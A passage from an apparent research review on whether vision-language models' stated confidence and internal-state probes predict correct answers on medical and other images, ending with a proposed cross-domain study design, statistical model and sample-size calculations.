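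The researchers then froze the models and trained probes on them. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether an answer is right. Their own method, DualRead, uses the state at two moments. One probe reads it just before the model starts to write, when it reflects only the image and the question. Another reads it after the answer is complete, together with the parts of the image whose internal representation most resembles that of the answer. DualRead averages the two resulting probabilities as log-odds:

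$$p=\sigma\!\left(\tfrac12\,\mathrm{logit}\,p_{\text{before}}+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{logit}\,p_{\text{after}}\right)$$

For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 combine to 0.75. The next table gives AUROC on SLAKE and average AUROC over six other question collections. SAPLMA and BICR are existing probes, described below.

| Signal | Qwen3-VL-2B, SLAKE | Qwen3-VL-2B, other six | MedGemma-1.5-4B, SLAKE | MedGemma-1.5-4B, other six |
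|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, original model | 0.579 | 0.696 | 0.615 | 0.590 |
| Stated confidence, trained model | 0.535 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.502 |
| SAPLMA | 0.942 | 0.697 | 0.942 | 0.687 |
| BICR | 0.934 | 0.644 | 0.930 | 0.635 |
| DualRead | 0.952 | 0.666 | 0.947 | 0.647 |

On SLAKE, the trained models' stated confidence is almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, while probes of their internal states separate the same answers extremely well. The internal states therefore contain plenty of information about correctness that the models' stated confidence does not reflect. This does not establish self-knowledge, because the probe that reads the state before the model writes its answer already reaches an AUROC of 0.926 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.914 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. That probe may largely have learned which questions the model tends to get right.

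Most of the advantage disappears on the other six collections, even though all six are medical. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the best probe does no better there than the stated confidence of the original, untrained model. This comparison is rough because the original model gave different answers and was somewhat less accurate.

Agreement between repeated answers carries across domains better than DualRead. Xie and colleagues compared the two on one of the six collections, the radiology set VQA-RAD. The AUROC of agreement among eight answers fell from 0.831 on SLAKE to 0.765 on VQA-RAD for Qwen3-VL-2B, and hardly changed for MedGemma-1.5-4B (0.740 to 0.739). DualRead's AUROC fell by 0.22 to 0.728 for Qwen3-VL-2B and by 0.19 to 0.756 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. Agreement has no fitted part that could be tied to SLAKE, but it requires eight full answers to every question.

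### From photographs to medical images

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a larger change of domain by training probes on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs and applying them to medical images. An earlier version of the study, *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy*, compared seven confidence signals, and the later version, *Adapt or Calibrate?*, compares nine. Of the nine, two use the probabilities of the words in the answer, three query the model again, and four are trained probes.

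| Signal | What it uses | AUROC on SLAKE | Certified coverage on SLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-likelihood | Average log-probability of the words in the answer | 0.659 | 11.5% |
| Token entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words | 0.658 | 11.5% |
| P(True) | Probability the model gives to its own answer being correct | 0.646 | 9.9% |
| Self-Probing | The model's rating of its answer from 0 to 100 | 0.632 | 0 |
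| Prompt Ensemble | Average confidence over the question and ten paraphrases | 0.634 | 3.6% |
| SAPLMA | Probe on one internal state | 0.628 | 0 |
| InternalInspector | Probe on a stack of internal states | 0.681 | 7.6% |
| CCPS | Probe on how internal states respond to small disturbances | 0.543 | 0 |
| BICR | Probe trained to contrast the real image with a blank one | 0.695 | 6.0% |

The five models are Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-14B, Gemma-3-27B, LLaVA-NeXT-13B and DeepSeek-VL2. Besides SLAKE, they answered questions from PATH-VQA, which covers pathology, and GMAI-MMBench, a large multiple-choice collection that also includes skin, eye and endoscopy images. Of the nine signals, Self-Probing is the closest to stated confidence. Its ECE was between 0.30 and 0.47 on the three collections, and it certified nothing on any of them.

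The last column comes from a procedure called Learn-then-Test. A hospital takes a sample of questions with known answers and tries 100 thresholds on the confidence signal. For each threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted answers and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. Among the thresholds whose upper limit is within the tolerance, say 20%, it keeps the one that accepts the most answers. With 100 thresholds, one of them could easily pass by luck, so the method divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among them, leaving 0.05% for each.

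That makes the test demanding. For a single model whose $n$ accepted answers are all correct, the bound in the study certifies a tolerance $\tau$ if

$$e\,(1-\tau)^n\le 0.0005,$$

where $e\approx2.718$. This takes 39 flawless answers at a tolerance of 20%, 82 at 10% and 168 at 5%.

The strictness is necessary. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also chose thresholds without a safety margin, using only the error rate in the labelled sample. On new questions, 409 of these 778 thresholds gave error rates above the 20% tolerance, compared with 1 of 210 certified ones.

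With a single threshold for all five models, the best certificate covered 11.5% of answers on SLAKE, 7.1% on GMAI-MMBench and none on PATH-VQA. The two nonzero figures came from token log-likelihood and token entropy, which involve no training. None of the probes trained on photographs did as well.

Results are much better for individual models than for the pooled set. On SLAKE, the best of four signals certified 54.6% of answers for Qwen3-VL-8B, 50.7% for Gemma-3-27B and 47.8% for InternVL3.5-14B. For the first two, that signal was InternalInspector, one of the probes trained on photographs. A hospital would normally run one model, so these figures are more relevant to it than the pooled ones, which depend on one threshold for models with very different accuracies. They also show that a signal learned on photographs can be useful on scans if someone sets the threshold with local labels.

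But these three models were the most accurate on SLAKE, with error rates of 28% to 35% before any gate, so the gate only had to bring errors down to 20%. The gate could certify 5% of answers from DeepSeek-VL2, which was wrong about half the time, and none from LLaVA-NeXT-13B. On PATH-VQA, where all five models were wrong more than half the time, it could not certify any answers with these signals. Choosing the best of four signals afterwards also weakens the guarantee, since each certificate has its own 5% chance of failing.

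At a tolerance of 5%, no signal certified any answers for any model. A small sample explains part of this, because even a flawless group needs 168 answers to be certified, which is a third of the total if a hospital has 500 questions for certification. But with 2,500 questions, 168 is less than 7%, and still no signal had a group of answers near the top with few enough errors. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found the same for stated confidence on glioma patients, using a less strict test.

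### What probes learn from local labels

A hospital with labelled questions can also use some of them to retrain a probe on its own images. On SLAKE, BICR's pooled certified coverage rose from 6.8% when all 1,000 labels were used to set the threshold to 37.6% when half were used to retrain the probe. On PATH-VQA, retraining with 2,500 labels raised it from zero to 11.4%.

SLAKE has more than eleven questions per image, so these certificates apply to new questions about images already in the labelled sample. Treating the image as the unit better indicates how the method would perform on new patients. On that basis, BICR certified nothing on SLAKE before retraining and 30.6% after it, so the benefit largely remains.

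Labels are sometimes better used for certification than for retraining. With 500 labelled SLAKE questions, the original BICR probe certified 48.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, while the retrained one certified only 5.1%. The original already ranked this model's answers fairly well, and retraining left half as many labels for certification.

Part of the pooled gain doesn't require a new probe. Fitting a Platt curve for each model on the same half of the labels raised BICR's coverage to 15.0%. Recalibration could improve the pooled gate because the five models had different curves, which can reorder the pooled answers. It kept each model's own answers in the same order, so it could not improve a gate for any single model.

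A simple classifier that used only the question's wording and its benchmark labels, such as category, ranked answers better than the original BICR probe on all three collections. The classifier had no access to the image, the answer or the model's internal state.

| Collection | AUROC, original BICR | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question plus original BICR | AUROC, retrained BICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
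| SLAKE | 0.695 | 0.786 | 0.813 | 0.835 |
| GMAI-MMBench | 0.627 | 0.688 | 0.705 | 0.723 |
| PATH-VQA | 0.589 | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.831 |

Adding the original BICR score to the question-only classifier recovers more than four-fifths of the ranking gain from retraining, so a retrained probe seems to learn mostly which kinds of question the model answers well. But the combined classifier certified 29.2% of answers on SLAKE, 1.0% on PATH-VQA and none on GMAI-MMBench, less than the retrained probe on all three, so the probe also learns something else. This extra information seems to matter most among the answers with the highest confidence.

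Much of the loss when a probe moves to a new domain probably occurs because the probe has learned which types of question the model answers well. A model may reliably name the plane of a scan but do badly at locating a lesion, and that pattern doesn't help a probe judge answers about road signs or welds. The same problem casts some doubt on DualRead's AUROC of 0.95 on SLAKE, since Xie and colleagues' main comparison has no question-only classifier.

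### Confidence when the image changes

A good confidence signal should fall when the image no longer supports the answer. The models Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested lost 61% of their correct answers when a blank image replaced the real one, so they did use the images. The researchers then substituted three unrelated photographs for the images in 5,000 GMAI-MMBench questions and identified the answers that never changed. These answers were correct slightly less often than the rest, which would justify confidence 1.71 points lower.

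P(True) was 1.36 points lower on answers that stayed the same when the image was swapped. None of the trained probes was significantly lower on these answers, before or after retraining, and SAPLMA and InternalInspector were about 2 points higher. Even BICR showed no drop, although its training contrasts real images with blank ones. This is a fairly weak test of any single answer, because the expected drop is small and the real image may still support an answer that didn't change. But it shows that a probe can predict correctness on average even if its score doesn't reflect whether the image mattered.

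Xie and colleagues got a more favourable result with a different design. They replaced a scan with another real one for which the same question has a different answer, and kept the cases where the model went from right to wrong. Their score is the share of these cases in which confidence fell, with ties counting as half. On SLAKE, the trained models' stated confidence scored about 0.5, which is chance level, while DualRead scored 0.784 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.819 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. Because the question stays the same within each pair, a probe cannot score well just by detecting easy questions. But on the other six collections, DualRead's scores fell to 0.624 and 0.634 and varied considerably between training runs.

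Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) altered the answer options instead of the image. When they hid the right option in multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy collapsed but their measured uncertainty barely changed. However, uncertainty on the original question did predict which answers would fail after the change.

Better calibration may not involve the image. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) tested models on neuroimaging questions and found that the improvement in smaller models came mainly from mentioning MRI in the prompt, even when no image was present. Few studies would detect this. In *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan, Karimi and colleagues (2026) found that only 14.7% of the studies they reviewed checked whether the model relied on the image.

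### Training models to state better confidence

The remaining option is to train the model to make its stated confidence informative. RLCR does this by rewarding a correct answer and subtracting the answer's Brier score from the reward. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) argue in *VL-Calibration* that a single confidence score is not enough for a VLM, because a wrong answer can come from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning about an image it read correctly.

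Their models therefore describe the image and state a visual confidence $c_v$, then reason and state a reasoning confidence $c_r$. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean:

$$c=\frac{2\,c_v\,c_r}{c_v+c_r}$$

A low score for either visual or reasoning confidence pulls their harmonic mean below the ordinary average. For example, a visual confidence of 0.9 and a reasoning confidence of 0.3 have a harmonic mean of 0.45, compared with an ordinary average of 0.60.

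The image descriptions had no correctness labels, so Xiao and colleagues estimated correctness during training. They covered 80% of the image and measured how much the probabilities of the description's words changed. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image. They combined this change with how concentrated the probabilities were to get the estimate, and penalised the model when its visual confidence differed from it.

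Across thirteen benchmarks, average ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098 for Qwen3-VL-4B, and AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763. No strictly increasing recalibration could have raised AUROC. Asking for two numbers, with no other change, gave an AUROC of 0.682, below the 0.694 for RLCR. Adding the training signal for visual confidence raised it to 0.751, and a final adjustment to the training brought it to 0.763.

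The trained model's confidence also fell much more when a necessary image was missing. On maths problems that needed an image, removing it lowered the original model's mean confidence from 0.93 to 0.70 and the trained model's from 0.83 to 0.22. This suggests that stated confidence does not always ignore the evidence. However, Yang and colleagues found that the same training did not make confidence more sensitive to single planted errors, so the model may be better at detecting that a problem is unanswerable than at detecting an error in its own answer.

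Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 varied visual reasoning problems and tested on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. None of their tests is a dedicated medical or driving benchmark, so their results cannot show whether this training would improve stated confidence on medical scans or street scenes. Xie and colleagues applied the same training method to SLAKE, a medical collection. On SLAKE, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.756 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.851 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. On the six other medical collections, it fell to 0.633 and 0.661, slightly above RLCR's 0.613 and 0.601.

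## What cross-domain study would settle the question

No study appears to have tested the same VLMs across several high-stakes fields with the same question format and confidence prompt. The results on ultrasound, driving, portraits and legal evidence come from different models, prompts and confidence signals, and any of these could explain why the fields differ. A study that held them constant could decide between the three views. Nobody has carried out the design proposed below, although most of its parts come from existing work.

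### Domains, models and prompt

Every model would answer a yes/no question about each image and state its confidence from 0 to 100. Brain MRI would be the baseline, because the two audits already show how eight open-weight models behave on it. The table gives one possible set of six domains. Images from the same group resemble each other, so the unit of analysis has to be the group.

| Domain | Question | Source of the right answer | Group |
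|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | Does this slice show a tumour? | Expert outline on the slice | Patient |
| Chest X-ray | Is there a collapsed lung? | Radiologists' outline, checked against a CT scan | Patient |
| Road scenes | Is there a pedestrian on the road? | Camera and laser-scanner labels | Drive |
| Aerial images after disasters | Is the marked building destroyed? | Ground inspection records | Neighbourhood |
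| Industrial inspection | Is this part cracked? | Inspectors' outline | Production batch |
| Baggage X-ray | Does this bag contain a knife? | The researchers' packing list | Bag |

The panel would include the eight models from the follow-up audit and at least four closed frontier models from different developers. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) ran the closed model GPT-5.4 and open-weight models with up to 235 billion parameters on the same brain scans, so such a comparison is practical.

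The prompt should make clear that models are to rate their confidence in their own answer, since GPT-4o seems to have given the probability of a fracture on wrist X-rays instead. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) asked models to state "how confident you are that your answer is correct", which is less likely to be misread in that way. Reasoning models also need a high enough output limit to finish. When Sabbaghziarani and colleagues limited Qwen3.6-27B to 2,048 tokens of output, it answered only 66.8% of slices, compared with more than 99% at 8,192. A model that runs out of tokens could therefore be mistaken for one that withholds an answer out of caution.

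### Design choices and the errors they prevent

A program would derive the labels from outlines or records, as in the audits. This avoids using a language model judge, whose errors could differ between domains. The study would also need to set a rule for borderline images in advance. In the follow-up audit, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues left out 70 slices whose outlines covered 1 to 24 pixels, because these were neither clearly positive nor clearly negative.

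The study would use unpublished images, because a model may have seen public ones in training and could answer correctly and confidently from memory. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) kept 200 questions private for this kind of test and put them to 15 frontier language models. To test closed models, the researchers would also need the developers to agree not to keep the images or train on them. Testing models on both the audits' public brain slices and new ones would give a rough check on memory, although lower accuracy on the new slices could also mean that they are harder.

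#### Matched accuracy

Because AUROC tends to rise with accuracy, the study should compare domains at similar accuracy. Randomly dropping right answers until accuracy is 70% in every domain would not work, because it would leave AUROC unchanged on average and so would not remove the effect of the original accuracy differences.

The images themselves have to become harder or easier. Fauzan and Surya did this with simulated fog on 1,000 photographs. The share of an object's light that reaches the camera is

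$$t=e^{-3.912\,z/V}$$

where $z$ is the distance to the object and $V$ is the visibility, both in metres. For an object 13.8 metres away, the median depth in their photographs, the share falls from 81% at a visibility of 250 metres to 3% at 15.6 metres. The models' accuracy at naming a marked object was halfway between its clean value and chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres. Researchers could adjust the visibility until each model reached, say, 65–75% accuracy. Mammen and colleagues drew the strength of each corruption at random from a range, which shows its average effect but does not allow this kind of matching.

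The researchers could add fog to road scenes and aerial images, but scans and X-rays would need added noise or lower resolution. These changes may cause different mistakes, so the domains could match more closely in accuracy than in the kind of difficulty. The researchers would choose the settings using a separate set of images.

The same series would show whether confidence falls as the evidence disappears. At a visibility of 1.95 metres, four of Fauzan and Surya's five small models were guessing, yet their mean stated confidence was between 0.61 and 1.00. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gives two conditions for a dependable gate. Confidence must fall when the evidence weakens, and raising the threshold must steadily lower the error rate. Adding blank images would extend the series to the point where no evidence remains, and a model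 forced to answer yes or no should then state a confidence of 50.

#### Case mix

Half the images in each domain would be positive, because the share of positives can by itself raise or lower AUROC when a model states more confidence in one answer than the other. For the four models with enough data in the follow-up audit, the two answers were equally reliable when 49–51% of slices were positive, so an even split largely removes the problem. The researchers could then reweight the results to represent rarer targets. If 1% of images were positive, for example, each negative image would count 99 times as much as each positive one.

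Positive and negative images must come from the same source so that a model cannot tell them apart by an irrelevant difference, such as the skull having been removed from the patient images in the follow-up audit.

#### Abstention

Each model would see every image twice, in separate conversations, once with an option to abstain and once without. Without the option, forced guesses cannot be distinguished from voluntary answers. But when abstaining is allowed, a model that abstains often answers a different and probably easier set of images than one that rarely does.

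The wording of the abstention option can affect when a model abstains. Fauzan and Surya's models chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" at about the visibility where their accuracy collapsed. With a plain "I don't know", one model abstained at visibilities up to 1.5 times lower than the point where its accuracy had fallen halfway. The study would use one wording in all domains and test the other on a sample.

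#### Human readers

Having people read the same images would help separate model errors from doubtful labels, such as an outlined tumour that is not visible in the slice. These readers would also state their confidence from 0 to 100, which would show how well confidence can predict correctness on these images.

A cross-domain study needs more than one human reader, because readers' accuracy varies. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three people answered the same 80 items and got 81%, 74% and 59% right. Gemma-4-26B got 69% right on the 71 items counted for it, so whether it beat a human depends on which reader it is compared with. The margins of error are about 10 percentage points either way. Five readers and 300 images per domain would be a reasonable minimum.

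#### Grouping

Images from the same patient are not independent tests, so the study would put all of them either in the set for choosing thresholds or in the set for testing them, and would calculate error margins by resampling whole patients. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues already resampled this way in the August audit. For road scenes, the study would group images by drive, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical.

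Treating answers to the same question as independent can produce a false guarantee. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had five models answer each question in SLAKE, a medical question set. When they treated all answers as independent, one probe seemed able to accept 26.9% of answers with an error rate of at most 20%. Treating the question as the unit reduced the share accepted to 6.0%. On new questions, the threshold based on independent answers had an error rate of 20.9%, above the 20% limit.

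### Existing datasets and benchmarks

A pilot could use public datasets. MESS combines 22 datasets in which people have outlined the objects. According to *CAT-Seg* (2023), it covers earth monitoring, medicine, engineering, agriculture, driving and maritime scenes. It is still in use, for example in *CorrCLIPv2* (2026). A program could turn its outlines into yes/no labels, as the audits did with tumour outlines.

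For *Roboflow100-VL*, Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) assembled 100 datasets with boxes drawn around objects. The 164,149 images include 29,758 industrial, 16,369 medical and 11,627 aerial ones. They checked that the boxes in each dataset were complete and redrew them where necessary. Completeness matters for negative labels, because an image without a box counts as free of defects only if any defect would have been marked. But both collections are public, so they can be used to test the procedure and help set difficulty levels, but not to replace new images in the main study.

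The calibration benchmarks each cover a different part of the design. *MVC-Bench* (2026) tests medical and general models across changes of domain, but the models are CLIP-type classifiers that do not state a confidence. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probability for five open and two closed models on six multimodal datasets, and reports ECE and AUROC. *ConfidenceBench* tests frontier models on private questions, but its categories are spatial reasoning, mathematics, word lookup and questions with no knowable answer, and it scores models with the Brier score.

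### Signals and outcomes

The study would record token probabilities and the agreement among ten repeated answers alongside each stated confidence. In the follow-up audit, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues name these two signals as the next to test. Comparing all three would show whether the two signals contain information about a model's errors that its stated confidence does not reflect. Ferdous found such information in token probabilities for degraded food photographs, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99. Some closed services do not reveal token probabilities, but researchers can measure agreement for any model by repeating the question.

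The main outcome would be AUROC within each answer, computed separately for "yes" and "no" and then averaged.

The next outcome is coverage at error limits of 5%, 10% and 20%. Unlike in the follow-up audit, the researchers would choose each threshold on one set of patients and measure coverage and error on another. Each gate would also have to beat the best rule that ignores confidence.

The last outcome is what happens when a threshold moves. If $\tau_A$ is the threshold chosen in domain $A$, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the selective risks in domains $A$ and $B$, the change in error is

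$$\Delta_{A\to B}=R_B(\tau_A)-R_A(\tau_A).$$

Suppose accepting answers with a stated confidence of 90 or above gives 8% errors on chest X-rays and 21% on baggage scans. The error rate then rises by 13 percentage points, and an airport using the hospital's threshold would exceed a 10% limit. Six domains allow 30 transfers from one domain to another for each model. The study has to report coverage, the share of answers accepted, for each transfer, because a threshold can keep errors low but be useless if it accepts almost nothing in the new domain. The reweighting in the follow-up audit changed the reliability of whole groups of answers but did not test a threshold carried from one setting to another.

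### Splitting the variation

Twelve models and six domains give 72 AUROC values. A multilevel model, a regression that allows for groups in the data, can separate the reasons why they differ:

$$A_{md}=\mu+\lambda x_m+\alpha_m+\beta_d+\gamma_{md}+\varepsilon_{md}$$

Here $A_{md}$ is the within-answer AUROC of model $m$ in domain $d$ at matched accuracy, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $x_m$ is the model's general ability, measured by its accuracy on unaltered images, and $\lambda$ is the gain in AUROC associated with higher ability. The term $\alpha_m$ covers other lasting differences between models, and $\beta_d$ covers differences between domains that affect all models. The interaction $\gamma_{md}$ represents unusually good or bad performance by a model in a particular domain. The sampling error is $\varepsilon_{md}$, and its size is known from resampling patients.

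Averages can hide the interaction between model and domain. If one model has an AUROC of 0.55 on brain MRI and 0.75 on road scenes, and another has the reverse, both models average 0.65 and so do both domains. All of the variation comes from the interaction, and the average would mislead a user in either field.

A large interaction also limits what more images can achieve. If $\sigma_\alpha^2$, $\sigma_\gamma^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the variances of the model, interaction and error terms, and the study has $D$ domains, then the reliability of the differences between models of similar ability is

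$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_\gamma^2/D+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/D}.$$

Adding images reduces only $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. If the model and interaction variances are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one domain, even with unlimited images, but it can reach 0.86 with six. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) apply a more detailed version of this approach to AI agents in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, and estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

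Six domains would still give only a rough estimate of how much domains differ. With six values from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their true spread runs from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. Twelve domains would narrow it to between 0.7 and 1.7 times. Adding domains would therefore help more than adding images, even if some of the new domains were small. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates how a multilevel model can reduce random variation in the estimate for a task with 200 items when it is analyzed alongside tasks with 10,000 or more.

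### How many images

The 5% error limit determines the size of the study. Suppose a gate accepts $n$ independent answers and all of them are right. If its true error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be $0.95^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, this chance must be no more than 5%:

$$0.95^n\le0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln0.95}\approx58.4.$$

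So 59 flawless answers are enough. If one of the accepted answers is wrong, the condition becomes

$$0.95^n+n\times0.05\times0.95^{\,n-1}\le0.05,$$

which takes 93 answers. These numbers hold for one threshold chosen on other patients, whereas Learn-then-Test needed 168 flawless answers to allow for 100 thresholds.

A gate that accepts few images needs a large pool to reach 59 acceptances. In the follow-up audit, seven of the eight models could accept at most 2.5% of patient slices even at a 10% error limit. At a 2.5% acceptance rate, reaching 59 acceptances takes about 2,360 images (59/0.025).

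However, a study planned for exactly 59 accepted answers would fail many good gates. With a true error rate of 2%, a gate has only a 30% chance of accepting 59 answers in a row without an error. With 234 accepted answers, the same gate could pass with up to six errors, and its chance of passing would be about 81%.

Images from the same patient add less information than images from different patients. With $m$ images per patient and a correlation of $r$ between their errors, the required number grows by a factor of

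$$1+(m-1)r.$$

The audits took nine slices from most glioma patients, at three depths in each of three planes. If the correlation is 0.3, the factor is 1 + 8 × 0.3, or 3.4. The table shows how many images the study would need in each domain.

| Share of images the gate accepts | 59 acceptances, independent images | 59 acceptances, nine images per patient | 234 acceptances, independent images | 234 acceptances, nine images per patient |
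|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2,360 | 8,024 | 9,360 | 31,824 |
| 10% | 590 | 2,006 | 2,340 | 7,956 |
| 25% | 236 | 802 | 936 | 3,182 |
| 50% | 118 | 401 | 468 | 1,591 |

The pilot should check the assumed correlation of 0.3. The factor of 3.4 is cautious because it applies fully only if the gate accepts or defers a patient's images together. If the gate accepted at most one image from most patients, the factor would be close to 1.

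A sensible target would be about 8,000 test images per domain, with nine from each of roughly 890 patients, plus perhaps 300 more patients for choosing thresholds. That would be enough to show that a gate meets the 5% limit if it accepts 2.5% of images and makes no errors, or if it accepts 10% with a 2% error rate. The follow-up audit had 1,206 slices from 150 patients, equivalent to about 390 independent slices at the same correlation. A gate accepting 2.5% of those would have had about ten independent acceptances, too few to show that it met the limit. This does not weaken the audit's negative result, since no threshold met the limit even within the sample.

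Measuring discrimination takes fewer images. With one image from each of the 890 patients and a model that is right 70% of the time on both kinds of image, the average within-answer AUROC would have a margin of error of about 0.04 if confidence were uninformative. That is small enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.6.

Each of the 72 gates has up to a 5% chance of passing when its true error rate is 5% or more. If all 72 were exactly at that limit, three or four would pass by luck. Dividing the permitted chance of a false pass by 72 raises the requirement from 59 flawless answers to 142. The study could apply this stricter test to any claim that one model is safe in one domain, and use the multilevel model for the general question.

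### What the results would show

The researchers should publish their cutoffs before running any model. The cutoffs in the table are suggestions. In the table, AUROC means the within-answer AUROC of stated confidence at 65–75% accuracy.

More than one view could be partly right. If AUROC were near 0.5 everywhere but transferred thresholds failed whenever the case mix changed, the general view would be right that confidence barely separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and the view that the gap depends on the population would be right about where the harm occurs. AUROC might also rise with model ability on unaltered images but not when accuracy was matched. Better models would then be more useful to a hospital, but only because they read the images better.

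| View | Results that would support it | Results that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is general | AUROC is below 0.60 for every model in every domain, while token probability or agreement reaches 0.70 for many of them | Several models reach an AUROC of 0.70 in three or more domains, and their gates beat the rule that ignores confidence |
| The gap depends on the population and the task | AUROC differs between domains by 0.10 or more for the same model, and thresholds that meet their error limit in one domain or case mix exceed it in another | AUROC differs by less than 0.05 between domains for nearly every model, and thresholds keep their error limits after a move or a change of case mix |
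| The gap shrinks with better models | AUROC rises with ability ($\lambda$ is clearly above zero), and frontier models' gates accept at least 10% of images at the 5% limit in most domains | AUROC does not rise with ability on matched or unaltered images, and frontier models' gates accept no more at the 5% limit than those of small models |
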